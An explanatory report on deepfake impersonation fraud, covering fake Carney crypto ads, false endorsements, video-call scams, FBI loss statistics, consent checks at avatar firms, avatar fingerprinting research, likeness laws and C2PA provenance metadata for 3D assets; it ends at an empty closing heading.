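According to Toronto Life's *An Ontario senior lost $900,000 in a crypto scam*, Skene assumed that a platform the prime minister promoted must be trustworthy. Other victims also trusted the place where they saw the video. Lynn Phaneuf, a retired teacher in Saskatchewan, saw a fake CBC News segment on the smart TV that he and his wife use mainly for news. BrokersView's *Canadian Senior Loses Savings to AI-Generated Deepfake Scam, Highlighting Expanding Fraud Problem* says the video imitated the presenter Rosemary Barton as well as Carney. Phaneuf also thought the offer sounded like something Carney's government might do.

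Deborah Friesen of Acton, Ontario, was watching craft videos, not looking for investments, when the advertisement appeared. "It looked exactly like Mark Carney, it was Mark Carney," she said. CP24's *‘I couldn’t stop crying’* (2026) puts her loss at C$83,000 in the headline and C$13,000 in the opening paragraph, so the amount is unclear.

In *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues counted more than 40 Facebook pages that had run AI-generated advertisements disguised as news since the start of Canada's 2025 election campaign. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which published the work, says the advertisements included seven deepfakes of Carney, most of them styled as CBC or CTV broadcasts. It couldn't establish how many people saw them.

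Meta, which owns Facebook, sold the advertising space and doesn't allow news on its platforms in Canada, so it should have noticed an advertisement that looked like a CBC bulletin. In Skene's case, the mortgage lender could also have asked why an 86-year-old wanted C$300,000.

Viewers who click through to check may still be deceived, because fraudsters sometimes control the linked page too. The Nova Scotia Securities Commission's *Top 3 investment frauds to watch out for 2026* describes a Carney deepfake that sends people to a realistic copy of a government website.

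### Endorsements nobody gave

Emily Schuman, who writes the lifestyle blog Cupcakes and Cashmere, posted a selfie taken in her car. In September 2026 it reappeared as an advertisement in which she held up a vial of weight-loss medicine for a telehealth company she had never heard of. *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises Arielle Pardes's report of the case in the Guardian. Another advertisement showed Schuman applying foundation for a cosmetics brand, and generated pictures on TikTok showed her promoting blood tests.

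These fakes relied on familiarity. More than 500,000 people follow Schuman on Instagram, and many of them presumably feel they know her taste. That familiarity also made followers suspicious, and they wrote to ask about the medicine because it didn't seem like something she would promote. Schuman and her manager then spent weeks pressing Meta before the advertisement came down. Fame was one reason she was easy to copy, and the amount of video available was another. Alice Marwick of the research institute Data & Society told the Guardian that influencers have "hundreds of hours of footage" online.

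Medical professionals are useful to imitate because viewers trust their expertise. *Pharmacist's stolen image used in 'dangerous' deepfake adverts for weight loss drug* (Deves, 2025) reports that the pharmacist Mary Baker learned from a former colleague that a Facebook advertisement for herbal weight-loss products used her picture. Baker thought the "before and after" pictures were ridiculous. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes a TikTok video in which a fake of a British academic, Professor Taylor-Robinson, talked about "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of the menopause. The video drew more than 365,000 views before TikTok banned the account. A colleague had spotted the video, and TikTok blamed a moderating error for leaving it up. *Deepfakes of well-known Montreal doctor raising alarm* (Roberts, 2026) reports that François Marquis, the head of critical care at a Montreal hospital, found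 videos of himself giving questionable health advice in September 2026.

In most of these cases, someone who knew the real person, or felt they did, noticed the fake. Such people are a small part of an advertisement's audience, and the fraudster needs to fool only the rest.

Some impersonators want to spread political content rather than sell something. A McGill University study identified at least 293 social media accounts that used deepfakes to spread divisive political content, some of them with the faces of Canadian influencers (Serapio, 2026, *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*). TikTok removed accounts in a network of this kind in November (CTV News, 2026, *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods*). An influencer whose face appears in such a video may lose followers or friends over opinions they don't hold,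 a harm that fraud totals don't include.

### Live calls and job interviews

The best-known live case dates from early 2024. According to a CNN report cited in Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences*, a finance worker in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The worker suspected a scam, but then joined a video call, recognised the finance chief and several colleagues, and paid out about US$25 million. Everyone else on the call was fake. Arup, a British engineering firm, later confirmed it was the victim.

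The call changed the worker's mind, which is unusually clear evidence that the likenesses mattered. The orders came from a senior person in front of colleagues, so both authority and familiarity influenced the worker. The worker could have exposed the fraud at any time by checking with Arup's head office, but did so only after paying.

In family emergency scams, the caller uses urgency to stop the victim from checking. *Ontario man loses $6,000 after falling victim to an emergency scam* (Foran, 2026) reports that the victim, Neil, lost C$6,000 after a call from someone who, he said, sounded exactly like his son. His description alone doesn't establish that the caller used a cloned voice, since a frightened parent on a poor phone line may imagine much of the resemblance. If Neil had hung up and called his son, he could have discovered the fraud at once.

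Job interviews are a newer setting for impersonation. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes online interviews in which the applicant's voice may be a deepfake. Signs include lips that don't quite follow the words and a cough that doesn't match the video. The impostor usually seems to want access to the company's computer network rather than money. Because the interviewers don't know the applicant, the fake has to be plausible but doesn't have to match a face or voice they would recognise.

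The FBI reports losses of almost $13 million from employment scams that involved AI. This figure is a poor measure of the harm done by fake applicants, because the FBI defines employment fraud as cases in which job-seekers wrongly believe they have been hired and lose money as a result. The total might not include the losses of a company that hires an impostor who takes confidential files.

### Impersonation inside virtual worlds

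In online games and social virtual reality, where people meet as avatars through headsets, friends may know each other only by avatar, user name and voice. Suppose the furniture shop's owner meets suppliers in a virtual showroom. A fraudster who has copied the owner's avatar and cloned the owner's voice greets a supplier there by name and asks for a refund to be paid into a new bank account. The supplier has seen this avatar in the showroom many times, so has little reason to be suspicious.

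An avatar's appearance is weaker proof of identity than a face on a video call, because two strangers can often choose the same ready-made avatar. An impersonator may be able to duplicate a custom avatar just by copying its file, without a generative model. AI matters more for imitating someone's voice. It also matters for lifelike replicas such as Meta's Codec Avatars, because someone who obtained the stored appearance could in principle control the replica.

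The platform could notice the impersonation more easily than the supplier, because it knows which account controls each avatar. But if the fraudster has stolen the owner's account, the account and avatar will both look right to the platform.

This risk is an inference from how such platforms work, and it has much weaker support than the risk from fake advertisements and calls, which have named victims. The FBI's totals can't show how common it is because the FBI sorts complaints by type of crime, not by where the criminal met the victim. A theft that began with a copied avatar in a game could be listed under identity theft, extortion or another heading.

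According to the FBI, sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate pictures of the victim, can begin in a game or on any app where people meet. It often starts when victims believe they are talking to someone their own age. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, across all kinds of sites. But a criminal can pretend to be a teenager without copying any particular person, and a cartoon avatar may be enough.

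### How much money people lose

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that it classed as "AI related", with reported losses of $893 million. That was about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. People aged 60 and over accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses.

A complaint counts as "AI related" if it contains a reference to AI. The total therefore includes scams in which a chatbot wrote the emails and no one imitated a real person. It leaves out victims who never realised that a video was fake, and the FBI says that many investment victims don't know how far AI was involved. The first error raises the total and the second lowers it, but the report doesn't show which is larger.

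Other totals measure different things:

- **US Federal Trade Commission:** Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to SmarterArticles. The figure covers scams with and without AI.
- **Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre:** Canadians lost C$103 million to crypto investment scams in 2025 by mid-July, as CP24 (2025) reported. This also includes scams without AI.
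- **Surfshark:** the company, which sells privacy software, counts $764 million in deepfake losses for the first half of 2026. It includes only cases in which news reports document a loss.
- **Consumer Federation of America:** beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the federation's estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud in 2025, including losses that nobody reported.

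The last two figures should be read with caution. According to SmarterArticles, the Guardian presented Surfshark's $3.7 billion total as the loss for 2026, although the total covers January 2020 to June 2026. Surfshark's figure for 2025 also rose from $1.1 billion in one chart to $2.5 billion in a later one. A total based on news coverage grows when journalists report more cases, even if the number of crimes stays the same.

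The federation's $6.3 billion estimate is about seven times the FBI's $893 million, and its estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so the federation seems to have applied the same multiplier to both. If so, it assumed that victims of AI fraud report it as often as other victims do, which is doubtful because many of them don't know that AI was involved.

The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so a comparable total for 2026 should appear in spring 2027.

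### What the likeness adds to ordinary fraud

Complaints that mention AI involved an average loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,700 for all complaints to the FBI. Much of that gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which is very costly, makes up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of the total. Comparing like with like gives a less dramatic picture:

| Type of fraud | Share of losses from complaints that mention AI | Average loss, complaints that mention AI | Average loss, all complaints |
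|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 7.3% | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to divert payments) | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Employment | 3.5% | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Government impersonation | 0.9% | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Romance and family emergency | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Technical support | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |

Average losses are higher with AI in four types of fraud and lower in two. The largest gap, in business email compromise, is based on only 135 complaints, so a few big thefts could account for it. People who lost a lot may also investigate more and so be more likely to mention AI. The figures don't show that AI reliably makes each victim lose more. They also don't show whether fake videos draw in people who would have ignored an ordinary scam, which may be the more important effect.

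In Skene's case, the fake Carney brought in C$350. Phone calls and a fake account balance, which fraudsters have long used without deepfakes, brought in nearly all the rest. But there might have been no phone calls without the first C$350, and nobody knows whether Skene would have answered an advertisement from a stranger. The FBI describes the same sequence in cryptocurrency investment fraud generally, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. Criminals make contact through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app, show the victim fake profits, and offer loans to encourage larger payments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, they demand taxes and fees.

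Some frauds gain little from a copied face or voice. Carrie Watrich of Barrie, Ontario, lost C$56,000 after a call from a fake bank investigator, as Foran (2026) reported in *‘I was shaking, I couldn’t speak’*. Most customers have never met their bank's investigators, so a caller has no particular voice to imitate. A cloned voice can help more in family emergency scams, but callers claimed to be grandchildren in trouble before voice cloning existed. The FBI attributes a little over $5 million of the 2025 losses to family emergency scams in which victims reported AI.

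A likeness helps an impersonator most when the victim knows the person and already has doubts, as the finance worker in Hong Kong did. A false endorsement also needs a likeness. Without Schuman's face, the advertisement for weight-loss medicine would have been an ordinary pitch from an unfamiliar company.

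## What stops an avatar being made or used without the person's consent?

The owner of the furniture shop agreed to become an avatar, but Emily Schuman, the blogger in the fake weight-loss advertisement, did not. A company that builds avatars may receive much the same request in both cases, with a customer uploading footage of a face and asking for a copy. Whether the company can tell the difference depends on what else it asks the customer for.

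### Consent checks before the avatar exists

The weakest check is a box the customer ticks to confirm they have permission. Avatar companies such as Synthesia and HeyGen also have the person being copied read out a statement of consent on camera, and check that the same person appears in the footage used to make the avatar. Some services also ask for an identity document, and some refuse to copy certain public figures. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, for example, keeps a list of blocked voices that includes those of election candidates.

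In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports concluded that four of the six companies it tested failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box or make a similar promise, so anyone with an account could upload speech from a TikTok or YouTube video. Resemble AI required a recording made on the spot, but according to NBC Miami, the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer.

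Descript, the sixth company, made the speaker record a specific consent statement. NBC Miami called this "somewhat effective" because the statement is hard to fake without cloning the voice on another service. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported Consumer Reports' view that the check was easy to bypass. Both descriptions can be true, since four other services would clone the voice for anyone who ticked a box. A strict check at one company therefore protects people no better than the laxest check at a competitor. The companies may have changed their checks since the test.

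Asking the person to read a new, random sentence each time stops someone from using old recordings, but not a voice clone that can read any sentence. Video checks have the same problem. OpenAI's Sora app asked people to record themselves before it would put them in generated videos, and in October 2025 the company Reality Defender said it had bypassed this check within a day, using public footage of well-known people. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it benefits from such findings, but a fraudster would try the same method.

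None of these checks applies to software that people run on their own computers. For *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026), Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues made tens of thousands of talking-head videos with three generators that anyone can download and that need only one picture of a face. They used recordings that actors had made for research, but the software would also have accepted Schuman's selfie. Blocked lists protect famous people but not the pharmacist or the influencer with a modest following. Dead people can't record a statement of consent, so someone else has to decide for them.

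A person may also consent to only some of what their avatar can do. The shop owner agreed to a replica that answers questions about delivery, but the same replica could recommend an investment. Withdrawing consent is harder still once someone has downloaded the files. NVIDIA's *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* explains that volunteers recorded for its research dataset can withdraw their recordings at any time, and that other users of the data must keep their contact details current so that NVIDIA can notify them of withdrawals. Most buyers of a commercial avatar would be harder to reach.

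### Recognising who is moving the face

A fraudster can steal an avatar that its owner made honestly and control it with their own face. A deepfake detector can't distinguish the fraudster's calls from the owner's, because both are synthetic. In *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos*, Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues proposed recognising the driver, the person whose movements control the avatar. Psychologists had already shown that people can recognise individuals by facial movement alone, even when it is shown on an average-looking head. For example, someone may raise one eyebrow more than the other, or smile more than most people while talking.

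The method uses software to mark 126 points on the face in each frame, such as the corners of the mouth, and measure the distance between every pair of points, scaled to a common size. It ignores skin, hair and colour. Each frame gives $126 \times 125 / 2 = 7{,}875$ distances, so a clip of 71 frames, about three seconds, gives about 559,000 numbers that describe how the face moves.

A neural network then reduces each clip to a point in an abstract space. Training moves clips with the same driver closer together and clips with different drivers further apart. In simplified form, the objective is

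$$s = e^{-d^2}, \qquad p = \frac{N}{N+Q+R}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two clips and $s$ is their similarity. For a given clip, $N$ is the sum of its similarities to clips with the same driver, whatever face they show. $Q$ is the sum for clips that show the same face with a different driver, so the network can't succeed by recognising the face. $R$ is the sum for the original driver's clips with their frames in random order. These contain the same smiles and frowns as the originals, so the network can tell them apart from the originals only by timing.

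With one clip of each sort, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the similarities are 0.78, 0.37 and 0.11, so $p$ is 0.62 and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is 0.47. If training moves the impostor's clip from a distance of 1 to 2, its similarity falls to 0.02, $p$ rises to 0.86 and the loss drops to 0.15.

Prashnani and colleagues needed videos in which they knew whose face was shown and whose movements drove it. They recorded 46 people on video calls, answering questions and speaking short memorised lines, and added 115 people from two existing collections. Three generators animated each person's portrait with that person's own movements and with everybody else's, which produced about 650,000 videos. They kept 35 people out of training for the final test.

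The system averaged an AUC of 0.85, and 0.83 on generators it had not seen in training. AUC is the chance that the system ranks a random clip driven by the owner as more owner-like than one driven by an impostor, so guessing would score 0.5. Two older methods adapted from deepfake detection scored around 0.7.

Prashnani and colleagues did not report error rates, but an AUC can be turned into a rough one. Assume that the scores for owners and impostors follow bell curves of equal width, and set the threshold so that both kinds of error are equally common:

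| System and test | AUC | Owners rejected and impostors accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Prashnani and colleagues, familiar generators | 0.85 | 23% of each |
| Prashnani and colleagues, new generators | 0.83 | 25% of each |
| Chapariniya and colleagues, same dataset | 0.877 | 21% of each |
| Vahdati and colleagues, video calls | 0.97 | 9% of each |
| Vahdati and colleagues, new datasets | 0.925 | 15% of each |

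An error rate of 23% is too high for a system that judges every call. If a fraudster controlled one call in a thousand and the system judged each call on a single clip, it would raise about 230 false alarms per thousand calls and still have a 23% chance of missing the fraudster. The system could be useful for prompting a second check, such as phoning the owner before changing a bank account.

Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing*, dropped the 126 points and worked from the video itself. Their network describes each frame as a set of features and subtracts each frame's features from the next frame's. If a frame's features are roughly a fixed appearance $a$ plus a changing movement $\mu_t$, then

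$$(a+\mu_{t+1}) - (a+\mu_t) = \mu_{t+1}-\mu_t$$

and the appearance cancels. Without the subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.649, which is good evidence that movement carries the signal. Longer clips helped, but doubling the length to about five seconds added only 0.014.

Some video-call systems save bandwidth by sending one portrait at the start and then only short codes for pose and expression. An attacker can send somebody else's portrait with codes from their own face. *Unmasking Puppeteers* (Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this from traces of the sender's face that remain in the codes, such as the distance between the eyes. The researchers trained a small network to bring out these traces, using pairs of different people in the same pose so that it could not rely on pose to tell them apart. The receiver's software compares the incoming codes with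 the portrait and flags a mismatch in a little over a second.

This method scored much better than the others and needs no earlier recordings of the owner. But it works only where the receiver gets the codes, and a fraudster who feeds a finished fake into an ordinary video call sends pictures instead. Sharp head turns, poor light and motion blur also weaken it.

Newer generators are a problem for this approach. Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues built a public test set of 66,069 videos from more recent generators and found that the systems they tried were still highly sensitive to changes in the generator or the source recordings. Prashnani and colleagues' result was more encouraging, but the three generators they used all date from before diffusion models became dominant. Chapariniya and colleagues did not test a fraudster who deliberately disguises their movements.

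*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) extends the idea to voice cloning that converts one person's speech into another person's voice. The original speaker's way of speaking may survive the conversion, but there is no human speaker to recognise when software reads out typed text.

The same serious limit applies to faces. The furniture shop's avatar takes its movements from generated speech, so if a thief ran it with a different script, there would be no human movements to identify the thief. Fingerprinting also works less well for people with little facial expression. It does not help Schuman, who never authorised an avatar and already knows that the one in the advertisement is fake.

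### Finding a likeness after publication

Video platforms can search for a face the way they search for copyrighted music. YouTube opened a likeness-detection tool to creators in its Partner Programme in October 2025. A creator supplies an identity document and a short video selfie, and YouTube looks for that face in uploaded videos. The creator then reviews the matches and can ask for removal. The tool does not distinguish fakes from real footage, so the matches can include genuine clips of the creator. At launch it did not search for voices.

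YouTube doesn't remove every face match. Under its privacy rules, reviewers consider whether a clip is realistic, whether it is parody or satire, and whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as endorsing a product. A sketch in which a comedian plays a politician may stay up, while a fake pitch for a cryptocurrency platform should not. Someone has to judge each clip because face matching alone can't distinguish the two.

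In October 2024 Meta began testing a system that compares faces in suspected scam advertisements with public figures' profile pictures. Judy Skene saw the fake Mark Carney on Facebook the following summer, so the test had not kept all fakes of public figures off the site.

People without a channel or a public profile benefit least from these tools, and anyone who wants YouTube's protection must first give the company a scan of their face. Searching uploads also misses live use, such as a fraudster wearing a copied avatar in a virtual showroom, until somebody posts a recording. A marketplace for digital assets would have to render a 3D head before a face matcher could be used on it.

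### Laws against sexual deepfakes

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a generated one that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

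The Act takes its definition of "visual depiction" from an older criminal law, which includes stored data that software can convert into a picture. That probably covers a 3D asset. But the duty to look for identical copies suits 2D files better, since each new camera angle on a 3D figure gives a different picture. The Act's definition of a fake excludes an obviously cartoonish avatar and a cloned voice on its own.

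Civil-liberties groups objected that 48 hours is too short to investigate, and that the Act provides neither an appeal for the person who posted the image nor a specific penalty for false requests. A cautious platform will delete a disputed picture, even if it belongs to a news report. The objection is fair, and Congress could have answered much of it by adding an appeal process. But it isn't a strong reason to leave sexual images of people who didn't consent online while the platform decides.

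Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The ban, added by an amendment that took effect in July, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Unlike a removal law, it can apply before a picture exists. It won't delete a model that someone has already downloaded, and it is too new to have an enforcement record.

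None of this helps most of the people whom fraudsters imitated in fake advertisements. Carney, Schuman and the doctors all kept their clothes on.

### A general right over face and voice

Many US states let people sue over commercial use of their likeness, but the rules vary. The NO FAKES Act would create a single federal right. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that platforms would have to remove replicas the person had not licensed. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts platforms' liability at up to $750,000 per work.

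Tech Times also says platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likenesses, which goes further than the removal duty Roll Call describes. The version senators introduced in 2025 was somewhere in between. After a complaint, a platform would have had to find and remove other copies with the same digital fingerprint.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms. The 2025 version exempted news, documentary, biography, criticism, satire and parody. But a court would apply the exemption too late to help a satirist whose clip is removed the day before an election, and automatic matching can't recognise satire. Yet a system that acts only on individual complaints leaves people like Schuman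 to find and report every copy themselves. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would reduce the conflict, though it would cost platforms money.

If people can license a right, they can also sign it away. The 2025 version limited an adult's licence to ten years and required a reasonably specific description of the uses, but an actor with little bargaining power might still agree to broad terms to get the part.

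On 30 September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked an attempt by his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to advance the bill, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

The Danish government's 2025 draft copyright law would let anyone, famous or not, object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. Protection would last until 50 years after death, so a family could object to an avatar of a dead parent. Heirs who dislike a biographical documentary could also try to block a digital recreation in it. The draft leaves room for parody and satire. It targets publication, so it would not stop someone from making a replica and keeping it private.

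The UK has no general right to stop others using your likeness. Celebrities can sue for "passing off" when a seller falsely suggests that they endorsed a product, as the singer Rihanna did successfully over a T-shirt. Such a claim depends on commercial reputation, so it would be harder to prove for Professor Taylor-Robinson, whose double talked about "thermometer leg" on TikTok. Data protection and defamation law may help in some cases, and creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent is a crime.

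Equity, the performers' union, is campaigning for stronger rights over voice and likeness. In December 2025 it asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win protection against AI, and 99% of those who voted said yes. Refusing scans gives actors some control over the studio recordings that make the best avatars, but it can't stop someone from copying them, or anyone else, from a single photograph.

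## Can signed metadata follow a 3D asset from creation to display?

A customer who rotates the furniture shop's chair on a screen can't see that an AI model invented the back. Signed metadata is the most developed way to record facts like that. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that builds on earlier projects by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft. The standard is open to anyone and voluntary. C2PA calls its signed record a manifest, or a Content Credential when addressing the public.

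### How a manifest works

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out how software builds a manifest. For the chair, the steps would be:

1. The generator writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as "a model created this chair" or "this photograph was a source".
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that depends on every byte, and stores the code as another assertion.
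3. It lists all the assertions, with a hash of each one, in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key that only the signer holds.

In symbols, with $H$ for the hash function and $k$ for the private key:

$$h = H(\text{file}), \qquad a_i = H(\text{assertion}_i), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_k\big(\text{claim}(a_1,\dots,a_n)\big)$$

One of the assertions contains $h$. If a forger alters the chair, the file no longer matches $h$. If the forger updates $h$, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if the forger updates the claim too, the signature $\sigma$ fails. The forger can then only discard the manifest and sign a new one with a different key, so a customer also needs to know who owns the signing key.

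A certificate ties the key to a named signer, usually the company behind the software or camera used. C2PA maintains a trust list of the authorities that issue these certificates, and its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) introduces companies to a conformance programme for their products. If a shop owner signs with a home-made certificate, the manifest is intact, but checking software doesn't recognise the signer. A trusted time-stamp lets the software confirm years later that the certificate was valid on the day of signing.

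When one file is used to make another, C2PA calls the first an ingredient. The new manifest can include the ingredient's own manifest, so the records can cover several generations of files. But the new file doesn't usually contain the original photograph, and without it nobody can recompute the photograph's hash. According to C2PA's explainer, the software therefore checks each ingredient when adding it and records the result. The chair's customer has to rely on the generator's check.

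C2PA's implementation guidance requires every manifest to record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. C2PA uses the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for the output of a generative model. Its *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes a separate AI-disclosure assertion and "regions of interest", which locate the parts of a file that AI changed. Regions could separate the chair's photographed front from its invented back. A region of a photograph can be a patch of pixels, but a region of the chair would have to be a group of triangles, and 3D programs would have to agree on how to identify those triangles.

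### Why moving one vertex breaks the hash

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code that starts with 2cf24dba. For "Hello", the code starts with 185f8db3. The two codes have no visible relation, although the words differ only in one capital letter.

The same happens to a mesh. Moving one corner of the chair from 0.5 to 0.501 metres along an axis can change as few as two bytes in a file of several million, but the hash is completely different.

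C2PA designed its hash to detect even small changes, because software can't tell which changes matter. A one-millimetre change to an armchair is trivial, but the same change may matter in a spare part meant for printing or a scan of a temple that archaeologists will measure. If the hash tolerated small changes, a forger could also make a large change in many small steps.

Harmless changes also break the match. If the owner opens the chair in an editor and saves it without changing anything, the program may write the triangles in a different order or round the numbers differently. The chair looks the same, but its old manifest no longer matches the file. Under C2PA, the editing software handles this by signing a new manifest for the new file and listing the old version as an ingredient.

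### Which 3D files can hold a manifest

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from December 2025, explains how to embed a manifest in pictures, video, sound, PDFs, fonts and even plain text, where invisible characters hold it. It has no instructions for any of the common 3D formats. C2PA has since published version 2.4, which may cover different formats.

| Format | Typical use | Place for a manifest under version 2.3 |
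|---|---|---|
| glTF and its one-file form, .glb | web pages and games | separate file |
| USD | film and animation | separate file |
| USDZ, a USD scene packed as a ZIP archive | 3D previews on phones | possibly inside, as for other ZIP files |
| PLY | point clouds and splats | separate file |
| SPZ | compressed splats | separate file |

USDZ, which is a ZIP archive, comes closest to being an exception. In ZIP-based formats, C2PA stores the manifest as a file inside the archive and hashes every other file. It also hashes the archive's table of contents, so nobody can add an extra texture unnoticed. This should work for USDZ, but the specification doesn't name the format, and a viewer might reject a package with an unexpected file.

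Software is further behind than the rules. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Supported file formats* lists no 3D format for the free toolkit that many developers use to add manifests. Docs.rs' *Asset handler architecture guide*, for version 0.84.0 of the same toolkit, shows no ZIP support either. According to a performance test on CodSpeed, a developer has written ZIP support, but in a separate branch of the code. The guide says that supporting a new format means changing only four files of code, so the main obstacle is that somebody has to decide where in a .glb file the manifest goes, and everyone else has to look for it there.

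Until then, a 3D generator can put the manifest in a separate .c2pa file or in an online store that C2PA calls a manifest repository. A separate file is easy to lose, because a customer who downloads the chair won't get the .c2pa file unless the shop sends both.

glTF files do have fields for a copyright notice and for the name of the program that wrote the file. Anyone can change these without leaving a trace, so they are useful to honest people only.

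The groups that maintain 3D formats have been working on features other than signed metadata. In early 2026 the Khronos Group, the consortium behind glTF, published a release candidate for storing Gaussian splats in glTF files, as Digital Production's *glTF learns to splat without losing the plot* (2026) reported. This would help indirectly, because a single agreed place for manifests in glTF could then serve both meshes and splats. GfxSpeak's *Khronos working on new glTF specification* describes plans for glTF 2.1 to build large scenes out of many separate files. A hash of the main scene file wouldn't cover a chair stored in another file, so the scene's manifest would need a hash for each file.

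The Metaverse Standards Forum, where companies and standards bodies discuss virtual worlds, has published use cases that describe what is needed, rather than a format. Its *NFT Metadata for the Metaverse (General)* (2025) calls for platforms to interpret an asset's provenance consistently but doesn't specify a metadata scheme. Its *Metaverse Universal Manifest (MUM)* (2025) is also a use case, despite its name. Slides from the Metaverse Standards Forum (2026) describe a glTF extension that marks a model as a character, which helps a game engine but doesn't record who or what made the character. The Alliance for OpenUSD, which develops USD, seems to have no public proposal on provenance.

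The clearest suggestion came from a mailing list message, *annotating X3D models to indicate production with AI tools* (Brutzman, 2025), which proposed that the Web3D Consortium consider C2PA for X3D, an older 3D format for the web. It also pointed to a draft for an "AI-Disclosure" notice that a web server would send with a page or file. The server could send this notice to the customer's browser with the chair, but the notice would be lost once the customer saved the file.

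### Following the chair

Suppose the owner photographs the chair, generates a 3D version, gives it a walnut finish, and puts it into a virtual showroom, where a customer takes a screenshot.

| Step | With ordinary software | What C2PA would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | no record | signed manifest inside the JPEG |
| Generation | no record | signed manifest in a separate file, with the photograph as an ingredient |
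| New finish | old manifest stops matching | new signature, with the old chair as an ingredient |
| Import into a game engine | manifest left behind | new signature on the finished showroom |
| Rendering | no record | signed video, if a server does the rendering |
| Screenshot | no record | new manifest that starts at the screenshot |

Signed metadata is easier to apply to photographs than to 3D assets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023. Adobe and several image generators also attach manifests.

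Signed metadata may cover only part of a 3D object, such as the chair's walnut finish. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* explains that in August 2026 the company started attaching C2PA metadata automatically to content that its AI tools generate or edit. If the owner generates the walnut grain with one of these tools and exports it as a PNG, the picture can carry a manifest, but that manifest describes only the picture. The editor may copy the PNG into the .glb file byte for byte, including the manifest, but a program that checks the chair may not look inside its texture.

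A game engine usually converts imported files into its own formats and compresses textures again for the graphics chip. This may leave none of the original bytes, so the chair's hash would have nothing to match. The developer could sign the finished showroom and list the chair as one ingredient among hundreds. This would preserve the chair's history if every earlier step had recorded it.

Rendering is the hardest step to fix because it happens in the customer's own browser. The customer would have access to any signing key the shop put there, so a signature made with that key would prove very little.

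A company that streams a world from its own servers can keep the signing key to itself, and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification introduced manifests for live video. The sender cuts the video into segments, then hashes and signs each one. Sequence numbers prevent reordering, and in one of the two methods each manifest also identifies the previous manifest.

But these rules suit a broadcast better than a game. The sender can't finish the hash of a two-second segment until it has generated the last frame, so the player either waits two seconds to see the effect of a key press or sees frames before any software can check them. Shorter segments reduce the wait but need more signatures. The rules also apply only to video packaged in the MP4 family of formats, and interactive services often send frames in other ways to save time. A recording of a Genie session would be simpler to sign, because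 Google could sign the finished file like any other video.

The screenshot is a new picture with no connection to anything before it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that re-encoding and most upload routes also strip manifests. A missing manifest therefore proves nothing either way, and C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without one.

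### What a valid signature doesn't prove

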